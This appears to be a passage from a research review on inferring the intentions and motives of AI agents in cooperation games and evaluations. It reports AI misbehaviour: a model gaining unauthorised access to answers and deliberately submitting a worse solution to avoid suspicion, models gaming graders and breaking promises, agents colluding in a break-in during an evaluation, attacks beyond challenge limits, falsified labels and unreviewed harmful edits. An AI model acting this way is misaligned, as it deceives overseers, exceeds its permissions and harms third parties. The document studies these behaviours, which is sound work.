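Outside a laboratory, players rarely have a reliable display of each other's intentions and more often have to rely on what the other player says. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) kept the same error rate and the same chance of continuing, but replaced the display with a message. With each move, a player had to send either "I chose A" or "I chose B", and could lie. The partner saw both the message and the executed move. The 312 participants played games in which cooperation gave the partner either 1.5 times or twice what it cost.

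At the higher return, messages raised cooperation in the first round of a game from 47% to 60%. At the lower return, cooperation fell from 39% to 28% with messages, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.

Most messages were true, 78% at the higher return and 68% at the lower. But the most important messages, those that excuse a defection, were mostly lies. When a player defected and claimed to have chosen cooperation, the claim was true only 24% of the time at the higher return and 8% at the lower.

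Partners were about as suspicious of such claims as they should have been. They cooperated after one 33% of the time at the higher return and 14% at the lower. They also considered the claimant's record. At the higher return, 52% cooperated after the excuse if the claimant had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% did if the claimant had used the same excuse in that previous round. When a player had cooperated and then openly admitted to defecting, partners cooperated 29% of the time, so a first excuse helped somewhat.

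When the return from cooperating was lower, people who usually opened by defecting and falsely claiming to have cooperated scored 0.43 points a round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. When the return was higher, people who usually opened by cooperating and truthfully saying so did best, scoring 0.95 points a round compared with 0.85 for the others.

The low-return games had the same payoffs in both studies. In those games, cooperation rose from 32% to 60% when players could see each other's intentions, but did not increase when players announced them. The comparison is rough because the participants came from different universities, but an obvious explanation is that nobody could fake the displayed intentions. A language model that explains its own defection as a mistake is announcing its intention, as Arechar's players did, so its partners have the same reason to check its record.

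### Inferring intentions from moves

A player who can neither see intentions nor trust messages has to infer intentions from moves. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built a program that does this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It treats each executed move as uncertain evidence of what the partner intended and learns how the partner responds to different situations. They compared it with a similar program that assumes the partner intended every executed move.

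Suppose the program thinks there is a probability *p* that its partner will intend to cooperate, and then the partner defects. Either the partner meant to cooperate and noise flipped the move, which has probability *pe*, or the partner meant to defect and noise didn't interfere, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*). An accident is the likelier explanation when

pe > (1 − p)(1 − e), which simplifies to p > 1 − e

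If one move in ten flips by accident, the program should excuse a defection only if, before the move, it put the chance that its partner meant to cooperate above 90%. At 95%, the chance that the defection was an accident is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. At 80%, it is only 31%. The threshold rises as accidents become rarer, and with a 1% error rate it is 99%.

This rule covers a single move. The full program plans several rounds ahead and can evaluate several consecutive moves together. With a five-round horizon and the beliefs it typically learned, it could attribute up to two defections to noise.

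Mahadew and Shock report that the program that infers intentions has a consistent advantage against tit for tat, but their tuning runs suggest that the advantage is small. With 10% noise, the versions they selected reached mutual cooperation in 63% of rounds with inference and 57% without it, and their average scores were the same.

When two copies of the program play each other, cooperation collapses between 10% and 15% noise. The table's second column shows the most mutual cooperation possible at each noise level, which two players would reach if both always meant to cooperate. The other columns show how much the programs achieved with neutral starting beliefs and with an initial belief that the partner would reciprocate.

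| Noise | Most possible | Neutral beliefs | Expecting reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 79% | 87% |
| 10% | 81% | 62% | 80% |
| 15% | 72% | 26% | 71% |

The collapse starts when one program wrongly infers from an accident that its partner is hostile. That program then defects on purpose. The partner correctly infers that this defection was intended and retaliates, and the first program correctly infers that the retaliation was intended too. Mahadew and Shock find that at 15% noise the programs can still tell a run of accidents from a run of hostile moves, but by then real hostility has become common. Each program has learned that after a cooperative round its partner has about a 76% chance of intending to cooperate again, so the chance that this lasts for five rounds is only 26%.

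Judging by intentions therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because it can't restore cooperation once both players really do intend to defect. But the last column shows that the collapse is avoidable. Programs that expected reciprocity from the start cooperated almost as much as the noise allowed, even at 15%. Updating less often also helped, because it gave each run of accidents less influence. In tuning runs with 5% noise and a three-round horizon, programs that updated what they had learned about their partner every 50 rounds reached mutual cooperation 82% of the time, compared with 17% for those that updated every five rounds.

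Forgiveness had a different drawback against win-stay-lose-shift. This policy cooperates every second round with a player who always defects, so the defector alternates between 5 points and 1. The defector averages 3 points, the same as under mutual cooperation, but the partner averages only half a point. With any noise, both programs learned to exploit the partner this way. The one that inferred intentions took longer to do so and scored slightly lower as a result, which is a drawback only if the aim is to earn points.

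The comparison somewhat favours the program that infers intentions, because Mahadew and Shock told it the true error rate and didn't tell the other program. They report that a simpler program recovers much of the advantage when its starting beliefs reflect the noise. The advantage also largely disappeared in the stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

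### Inferring motives

A partner who defects on purpose may be selfish or may be answering an earlier defection. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that tries to tell these motives apart. It counts its own payoff in full and multiplies its partner's payoff by *p*, the probability it currently assigns to the partner having the same motives as itself. If helping takes 1 point from its own payoff and adds 3 to its partner's, it helps whenever 3*p* is greater than 1. Since *p* starts at one half, it begins by helping.

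Suppose Alice declines to help Bob at her first chance. If Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, he concludes that she is probably selfish. But if she declines just after he has refused to help her, she may be either selfish or a reciprocator who no longer trusts him. To judge which is more likely, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him. A player who looked only at her intended move would treat the two refusals alike.

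Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the Bayesian Reciprocator into simulated populations in which successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among fixed strategies such as tit for tat and win-stay-lose-shift broke down once the error rate passed 10%. The Bayesian Reciprocator still outcompeted all the others at two to three times that rate. It became more forgiving as it grew surer of a partner, as the rule *p* > 1 − *e* would suggest, and an early defection did more damage than a later one.

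The Bayesian Reciprocator coped less well when players saw different things. In a version where each pair met only once and everyone watched, cooperation survived with more than 20% of actions going wrong, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5% of actions. It assumes that everyone who watched an interaction saw the same thing, so observation errors lead players to form conflicting beliefs without realising it.

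These simulations also made the inference easier than it would be in practice, because the player chose from a short list of possible types that always included the right one. Good motives alone also aren't enough for the player to help a partner, because it values only partners it believes are like itself. If it became certain that a partner was an unconditional altruist, the formula would give that partner's payoff no weight.

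### Reputations and justified refusals

When partners keep changing, players often have to rely on reputations. Researchers usually study this with a donation game, in which a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, and observers then rate the donor good or bad. Pires and Santos compare four rules for rating donors.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
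|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Observers using Simple Standing or Stern Judging excuse a donor who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2022) explains that they judge the action that took place, "intended or unintended", together with the recipient's reputation, so the excuse doesn't depend on the donor's intentions.

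As a result, donors who try to help can earn good ratings less often than donors who refuse. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) separates execution errors, in which a donor means to help but fails, from assessment errors, in which an observer assigns the wrong reputation. Suppose execution errors happen 10% of the time and assessment errors 5%. A donor who means to help a good recipient then earns a good rating with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, a donor who means to refuse a bad recipient earns one 95% of the time, because a refusal can't fail by accident in this model.

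Cooperation can be stable despite some assessment errors. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that if these are the only errors and occur at rate μ, stable cooperative rules exist when (1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit of help and *c* its cost. If the benefit is twice the cost, such rules exist as long as observers are wrong less than a quarter of the time.

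Private reputations, where each observer keeps a separate list, are more fragile because one mistake can damage two reputations. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) gives an example with three people. The third mistakenly thinks the second is bad and refuses to help them. The refusal is justified by the third person's own list, but the other two think well of the second person, so they rate the third as bad.

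Pires and Santos calculate how much cooperation survives when reputations are private and each kind of error happens 1% of the time. Cooperation falls almost to zero under the three rules that consider the recipient's reputation. It is highest under Image Score, though still below 65%. Image Score judges only the action, so it never excuses a justified refusal, but its users don't have to agree about the recipient. A rule that considers context can therefore do worse than one that doesn't, if the people using it disagree about the context.

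They then add an artificial agent that helps only people it considers good. Under Simple Standing, cooperation among the humans in the model rises sharply even if they deal with this agent only occasionally, because its choices help separate the reputations of cooperators and defectors. The agent increases cooperation less if people judge it only by whether it helped, because its justified refusals then hurt its reputation. Under Shunning, anyone who deals with a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, whether they help or refuse. Judging the agent only by whether it helped is more lenient in this case and leads to more cooperation.

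## Whether an AI agent's intentions can be established

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated player could infer its partner's motives by choosing from a short list, but nobody has such a list for a language model. An assessor has to infer a model's motives from its choices, the reasons it writes down, the activity inside its network and how it responds when someone changes its situation.

### Logged choices

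A tester who adds execution noise can record the intended action before applying the noise. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did this when copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small language model, played prisoner's dilemmas with 10% noise, so they can tell from their log which defections were accidents.

The log doesn't show why a copy defected. Some copies had hidden instructions to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, but to defend their score against exploitation. When players couldn't send messages, these "benevolent" copies cooperated in only 28% of rounds, so anyone who read only the log would think they were selfish. They may have been retaliating, or the instruction may have had little effect. In another game, a copy with neutral instructions defected in round 6 and explained that it wanted to "probe the opponent's strategy". In the log, that defection looks the same as an attempt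 to get the higher payoff.

A longer log narrows the possibilities, but it can't separate two motives that lead to the same moves in every situation it covers.

### Written reasons

An agent's messages to its co-players are often worthless as evidence of its intentions. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some model copies that they could mislead their opponent. Promises of cooperation made up 89% of these copies' messages when they defected and 75% when they cooperated, so a promise was almost no help in predicting the move. Reasoning that a model writes for itself or for a tester might be more informative, because the co-player never sees it.

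Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, built a test around this idea. Eleven language models and 50 people played 24 games that mix cooperation and competition. The models gave a rationale of up to 120 tokens with each move. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as judge and scored each rationale on eight dimensions, including concern for mutual benefit, self-interest, willingness to punish and intent to deceive. A score of 0 meant the text contained no evidence of the dimension, 0.5 meant weak or ambiguous evidence, and 1 meant explicit evidence. The judge had to quote the phrase that supported each score and was told not to guess at hidden thoughts. It scored every rationale five times, and the researchers used the median score.

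Xie and colleagues scored behaviour and messages separately so they could look for mismatches between them. In one example, Kimi-K2-Thinking played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.1, and both models knew which round was last. The table gives Kimi's scores out of 100.

| Rounds | Behaviour | Concern for mutual benefit | Self-interest | Strength of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
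| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 22 |

Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Its behaviour score hardly changed before then, but its rationales had already come to emphasise self-interest much more, and its promises had become vaguer. In a second example, an agent wrote "I will keep cooperating to the end" in round 9 and defected in round 10. The judge gave its late rationales 71 out of 100 for intent to deceive. Both are worked examples, so they show that cooperative play can accompany opportunistic reasoning but not how often it does.

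As in CoopEval, the prompt also encouraged such reasoning by instructing every model to maximise its own payoff. Under standard game theory, a player with that goal should defect in a known last round.

The required reply format raises another doubt because it put the action before the rationale. Unless a model reasoned beforehand, as Kimi-K2-Thinking does, it produced its move before its explanation, so the explanation could be accurate but couldn't have led to the move.

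Xie and colleagues also found that models built for extended reasoning scored far higher for their rationales than for their messages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 97 for reasoning and 72 for communication. In a simplified form of poker, the scores were 94 and 50. The overall reasoning score rewards qualities such as planning ahead and anticipating an opponent, which a ruthless player can have as easily as a kind one, so the gap should not be read as concealment.

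To check the judge, three experts rated 200 games and largely agreed with it. This shows that the judge evaluates rationales much as people do, but not whether the rationales describe what actually produced the moves. Xie and colleagues say they measure the quality and consistency of stated reasoning, not its faithfulness.

A model's written reasoning can still reveal intentions that no log of its actions would. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the submission would have noticed only a mediocre answer.

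But models don't always write their reasons down. Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, which are versions saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, in 39% to 42% of transcripts. They reasoned explicitly about the grader in only 30% to 32%, so they took some of these actions without mentioning it.

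The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning than earlier models did, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The absence of suspicious reasoning never proved that a model had good motives, and it is becoming weaker evidence of them. If a model writes out a plan to break a promise and then breaks it, the plan is still strong evidence that it intended to, because a model with honest aims would have little reason to write it.

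### Inside the network

An assessor who can't rely on a model's words can look at its activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues investigated broken promises with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. In rounds where a deceptive copy of Gemma pledged to cooperate, it chose to defect 83% of the time. In a few others it chose to cooperate but noise changed the move to defection, which looked to the co-player like a broken promise too.

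They tested how well different kinds of evidence separated the planned lies from the accidents, and reported the results as AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen planned lie a higher score than a randomly chosen accident, with ties counting as half. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair correctly gets 1.

| Evidence given to the classifier | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
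|---|---|---|
| Words of the private reasoning | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |
| Words of the message | 0.65 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Activations | 1.00 | Not given |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the activation probe's AUC dropped to 0.39, so it hadn't simply memorised which games contained lies.

The poor score for private reasoning is weaker evidence against its usefulness than it seems, because the classifier counted only single words and pairs of words. A model weighing two moves may well write both "cooperate" and "defect" whichever it picks, and it is hard to tell from word counts which one it chose. A person who read the reasoning, or a judge model like the one in M3-Bench, might have done better.

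The perfect score for activations also rests on only 25 accidents in 1,261 rounds. Even if the probe classified all 25 correctly, its error rate on accidents in general could be as high as about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level, and higher if accidents in the same game resemble each other. Tirapongprasert and colleagues list the copy's decided action among the facts from the prompt, probably by mistake. That fact alone would separate planned lies from accidents perfectly, but the classifier that supposedly had it scored only 0.76.

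The larger problem is that the probe may not have detected deceit. The researchers took the activations at the token where the model declares its move. In a planned lie the model was declaring a defection, and in an accident it was declaring cooperation. A probe could therefore score 1.00 by detecting which word the model was about to output. It would then have recovered only the intended action, which the log already contained.

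Testing a probe for motive would be harder. Researchers would need to compare rounds in which the model declares the same move for different reasons, such as defecting to retaliate and defecting to exploit a trusting partner. They would also have to read the activations before the model declares its move, and try the probe on games unlike those it was trained on.

Even a probe that passed might be detecting something that only accompanies the motive. Researchers can test for this by altering the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues leave this to future work, but Anthropic has done something similar with its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Højmark and colleagues, probes found that the model represented training tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of its grader,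 the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is much better evidence than a probe result alone that the representation of the grader was influencing the model's behaviour.

### Raising the price

Researchers can also change a model's situation instead of its network. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) proposed an early test of this kind in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. In their example, a man who volunteers at a charity may want to help, or he may want to impress a date who works there. If the charity moves the date to another site and he stops coming, we learn something about his reasons. Making the shifts longer would be a gentler version of the same test.

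Mao and colleagues set two conditions for saying that one agent acts more morally than another. It must keep helping even as it has to give up more to do so, and it must respond normally to losses when nothing moral is at stake. Without the second condition, an agent that kept helping only because it never adjusts to anything would count as more moral.

The researchers tested the idea on simple agents in a simulated orchard. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could reach only the shrubs, often failed to grasp the fruit, and could digest only the yellow kind. The tall agent helped if it picked a yellow fruit that the short agent had tried and failed to get, then dropped it for the short agent to eat. The researchers made helping a greater sacrifice by widening a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, since the tall agent couldn't eat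 while crossing it.

Each tall agent had a different degree of concern for its partner built into its reward:

adjusted reward = own reward − β × (amount by which its own recent reward exceeds its partner's)

The subtraction applied only when the tall agent was ahead. The agent with β at 0.75 kept helping more than the one with β at 0.5 as the desert grew. The agent with β at 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping required a greater sacrifice.

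The test ranked the three agents in the right order, which is encouraging because the researchers knew the answer in advance. But they didn't run the second half of the test, which uses a morally neutral behaviour, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They doubted that the agents would have noticed if the short agent had disappeared. Persistence alone is also ambiguous, because a volunteer who badly wants to impress someone will put up with long shifts too.

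### Changing what the model believes

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI set out to distinguish two motives that usually lead to the same behavior. A model may do what people want because they want it, or because it expects the grader to reward it, which is called reward-seeking. Observing the model can't show which motive it has as long as the grader rewards what people want.

Their solution was to give the model false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure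 is the difference between two rates of the same behaviour:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and leadership doesn't − rate when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The two parties' wishes must conflict for the test to show which party the model is trying to please. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. It appeared to be obeying the law, but it was still trying to please the leadership.

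Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model that recognises a test may do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, a model followed the users' wishes over the grader's, just as a loyal model would have, but it did so because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The main experiments used checkpoints from an o3 training run for capability only, with no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding job. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

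| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief about what the grader wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. Someone who tested only the late copy in the right-hand column would have seen it keep its promises 91% of the time, but most of that honesty depended on what the model thought the grader wanted. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced the same pattern.

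The increase also appeared in choices with no moral content. Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader's preferences more often than the early one did, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Training made much less difference when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders specifically rather than to instructions in general.

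Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose motives they thought they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the results showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers argue that this version had learned its role poorly. They may be right, but the check is less convincing if its one failure can be blamed on the test case. They ran a fairer check on models that came from another group, Redwood Research, and had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Cheating raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

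This is the strongest behavioural evidence about motive so far, but it supports only a limited conclusion. It comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, not from games with other agents. It is valid only if the extra training changed only the intended beliefs. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, since the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs. The method also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

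The method doesn't depend on written reasoning, so the trend towards less visible reasoning doesn't undermine it. But it can't replace visible reasoning, partly because it can't be used while an agent is working. The coding-style experiment needed 36 specially trained copies for each checkpoint. The researchers also worry that more capable models might notice the implanted beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute similarly thinks that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

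### The Hugging Face break-in

An assessor sometimes has to work out an agent's motives after an incident. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, distinguish this kind of investigation from auditing a model before release and monitoring it in use. Unlike an auditor, who can choose the test situations in advance, an investigator starts with whatever evidence the agents left behind.

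In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers.

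An agent had a reason to break in whether it wanted the answers or wanted to know how it would be scored, so the break-in alone couldn't show its motive. The right fix depends on that motive. Better protection of the answers would remove the temptation for agents that wanted them, but agents that wanted to know how they would be scored might look for that information in any evaluation that withheld it.

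METR's conclusion is about the main motive of a large group, so it doesn't establish what any one of the 700 agents intended. Some may have joined because others asked them to. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite the incident as a case of agents that are well aligned individually but collude as a group. The results from o3 suggest another possibility, that many of the agents were already inclined to track their grader and the messages only helped them act on that inclination. Those results come from a different model, so they make this explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

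Investigators could test METR's interpretation by running copies of the agents in a simulated version of the evaluation and telling them at the start how it was scored. If the copies then lost interest in breaking in, curiosity about the scoring was probably the reason. If they carried on, curiosity wasn't the only reason. The copies would have to believe the simulation was real, which would be hard to achieve with agents so interested in how evaluators judge them.

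Logs alone are also becoming less reliable for spotting such incidents. When the UK AI Security Institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. This shows that they are able to do so, but it is weak evidence of what they would choose to do, because they were told to escape.

### The least evidence a claim needs

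An assessor can claim that an agent intended to cooperate on a particular move only if the agent's selected move was recorded before noise or a tool failure could change it. Without that record, the assessor can only estimate the probability that the agent intended to cooperate, using the executed moves and a known error rate.

To support a claim about an agent's motive, an assessor also has to name at least one rival motive, find a situation in which the two motives would lead to different choices, and show that the agent's choices fit the claimed motive. Rationales and probes can suggest which rivals to test and can strengthen a result, but they can't replace this test. For example, an agent that cares about its partner and one that wants to sound as if it does could both give the same sincere-sounding rationale.

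Suppose an agent playing the two-dice game picks the fair die 90% of the time, and its developer says it does so for the Responder's sake. The obvious alternative explanation is that it wants to look good to the tester. To distinguish between the two, the tester could apply Ward and colleagues' definition of intention by guaranteeing the Responder $2 whatever the roll, while leaving the agent's own earnings unchanged. An agent that cared only about the two players' earnings would then have no reason to give up 67 cents, so it should switch to the selfish die. An agent that picked the fair die to look good might well keep picking it.

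If the rate fell from 90% to 50%, about 17 rounds with the guarantee and 17 without would usually be enough to detect the change, by the 80% standard used earlier for comparing agents. A fall from 90% to 80% would take about 196 of each to detect. If the rate didn't fall, the tester would still have to check that the agent had understood the new rule and that it adjusts to costs when nobody else is affected. An agent that always picks the first option listed would also keep picking the fair die.

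The agent might also switch because it guessed that the tester no longer cared which die it picked. To rule that out, the tester would need something like Højmark and colleagues' pairs of copies, which hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. The tester should also try the procedure on agents trained to have a known motive, since a method that can't identify those motives is unlikely to identify ones that weren't deliberately trained in.

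Even then, the claim covers only the kind of situation tested. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats. An assessor who lacks a contrast can still report which die the agent picked and what reasons it gave, but should not draw a conclusion about its motive.

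## What a policy-level assessment would require

To assess an agent's policy, a tester has to put the agent in many situations with many different co-players, because knowing why it picked the fair die in one kind of situation doesn't tell us what it will do in another. The fullest attempt to do this with language-model agents is the 2024 Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues describe.

### The Concordia contest

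Concordia is a text-only simulation. Agents read what is happening around them and write what they try to do, and a Game Master program decides the result. The contest's designers separated the environment, which sets the rules, from the co-players in it, so that they could change one without changing the other.

The five environments had friends choosing which pub to visit, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The designers also wrote co-players with fixed habits, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or a willingness to cooperate only with cooperators.

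Each entry played in the two modes described earlier. As a resident, it had to keep cooperating with its copies despite a few outsiders. As a visitor, it had to work out the conventions of the designers' co-players. Teams developed their entries on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 new ones with different settings and co-players. A few of the new scenarios included uncooperative co-players, to see whether an entry would let them exploit it.

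Entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score in each scenario (0) to the best (1). They did worst where they had to persuade others, negotiate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Only five did reliably better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent".

The top five entries and the baseline then played each other in a final. The first-round leader had been 111 points ahead of the baseline on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, but it finished the final in last place, 26 points behind the baseline. The entry that had come fourth in the first round won. Under three other ranking methods, the former leader came fourth in the final instead of last, but the winner was the same. An entry's standing therefore depended partly on which opponents it played.

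The contest scored outcomes to estimate the value of policies. An entry's average result over environments, co-players and both modes approximates the value of its policy, V(π), for that mix of situations. Judging by outcomes and judging by policies are compatible in this sense, because a tester can use outcomes as evidence about a policy.

### Choosing situations and co-players

The tester has to state which situations the test represents and how much each one counts. Some situations should stay secret until the evaluation. Several Concordia teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, possibly because they had tailored their agents to the public ones.

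Testers can also draw situations from real use. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had the new model write it. Another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a realistic sample of one company's internal coding work, but not of negotiations between agents that belong to different people.

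The co-players should include copies of the agent, strangers, agents that try to exploit it and agents that can't retaliate. If a tester leaves out the last group, an agent that cooperates only to avoid retaliation will look the same as one that cooperates with everyone.

### Repetition, errors and records

Each combination of situation and co-player needs enough runs to average out chance, as the earlier calculations showed. Rerunning the same scenarios can't replace adding new ones. Smith and colleagues give the average score a standard error of only 0.005. But if scenario averages typically differed by about 0.2, the standard error for predicting performance in new scenarios of the same kind would be about 0.2/√14, or 0.05, however often the entries replayed the original 14.

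The tester should also insert errors, because some parts of a policy never appear without them. Suppose two agents have cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. The tester flips the partner's move in one run and the agent's own move in another. The agent's next choices in the two runs together distinguish three policies that had looked identical, which neither run could do alone.

| Policy | After the partner's accidental defection | After its own accidental defection |
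|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Tit for tat | Defect | Cooperate |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Defect | Defect |

A language model may follow none of these rules, but repeating the two interventions would still show how likely it is to cooperate after each kind of accident. The tester has to decide whether to tell the agents that errors can happen, since an agent that doesn't know this has no reason to excuse a defection.

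In Concordia, the Game Master would be a good place to insert errors, because it already determines whether an attempted action succeeds. It could record the attempt and the resulting event separately, so that nobody mistakes a failed attempt to help for a refusal. In a related check, Smith and colleagues asked a language model to compare the strategy written into each entry's code with its logged actions. They found inconsistencies, many of which they attribute to the limits of the underlying model. A log of attempts would be better evidence of the agent's intentions than the strategy in the code, which shows what the programmers intended.

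### Searching for rare betrayals

Ordinary sampling can easily miss rare misbehaviour. In a simulated research task that Apollo Research ran for the GPT-6 Astra system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. A test of 100 runs would have missed this 84% of the time. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained what harm inaccurate labels would do, and Astra falsified none.

A search therefore has to vary the situation as well as repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the rules more clearly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

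A cooperation test could give an agent access to its partner's savings, remove the partner's ability to retaliate and announce that this is the last round. A betrayal under these conditions shows what the agent might do, but not how often it would happen in use. If the agent betrayed its partner in 12% of these tests, and the same conditions arose in one of every 10,000 real interactions, we should expect about 12 such betrayals per million interactions.

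### Defining the agent

The test must also specify what the agent is. Every Concordia entry ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and teams wrote only the surrounding code, which could manage memory, do calculations and process observations. Their first-round ratings still ranged from 1412 to 1588, so a test of Gemma 2 alone would not have identified the winner.

Small changes to the set-up can matter even more. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied two copies of a model working on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One copy, the requester, needed a change to a file that only the other copy, the owner, could edit. Under the rules, agents had to send such requests to a reviewer, but the reviewer stopped responding after two tasks. The owner could then make the change without review, as a favour to the requester. Nobody told it to help, and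 it earned nothing for helping.

The table shows how often GPT-6 Luna did such a favour under different conditions.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|
| Standard set-up, with 15 turns for the owner | 86% |
| Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| Agents told to edit only what their own task needs | 0% |
| No shared message channel | 20% |
| 8 turns for the owner | 43% |
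| 4 turns for the owner | 0% |
| 4 turns, with an instruction to help | 87% |

Calling GPT-6 Luna helpful would be true in some rows and false in others. The agent should be defined as the model together with its instructions, memory and tools, because together they determine how it responds to a situation. The message channel and the reviewer are better treated as part of the situation. The turn limit could go in either category, as long as the tester reports it. If a developer rewrites the prompt or adds a memory, the old results may no longer apply. For example, when Choudhury and colleagues let agents remember earlier tasks in a second benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash's favour rate rose from 71% to 87.5%, while GPT-6 Luna's fell slightly.

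### Whose benefit counts

The favours also raise the question of what a cooperation score should reward. In half of the tasks after the reviewer went silent, the obvious change broke software belonging to an absent third team. There was always a safe way to help the requester, but the tests the agents could see still passed after a harmful change, so the owner got no warning. The table gives the results when the two tasks before the reviewer went silent were harmless. The last column comes from the second benchmark, CooperBench, which uses real software projects and has no absent team.

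| Model | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm, where harm was possible | Tasks with a favour in CooperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43% | 75% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29% | 0% | 89% |

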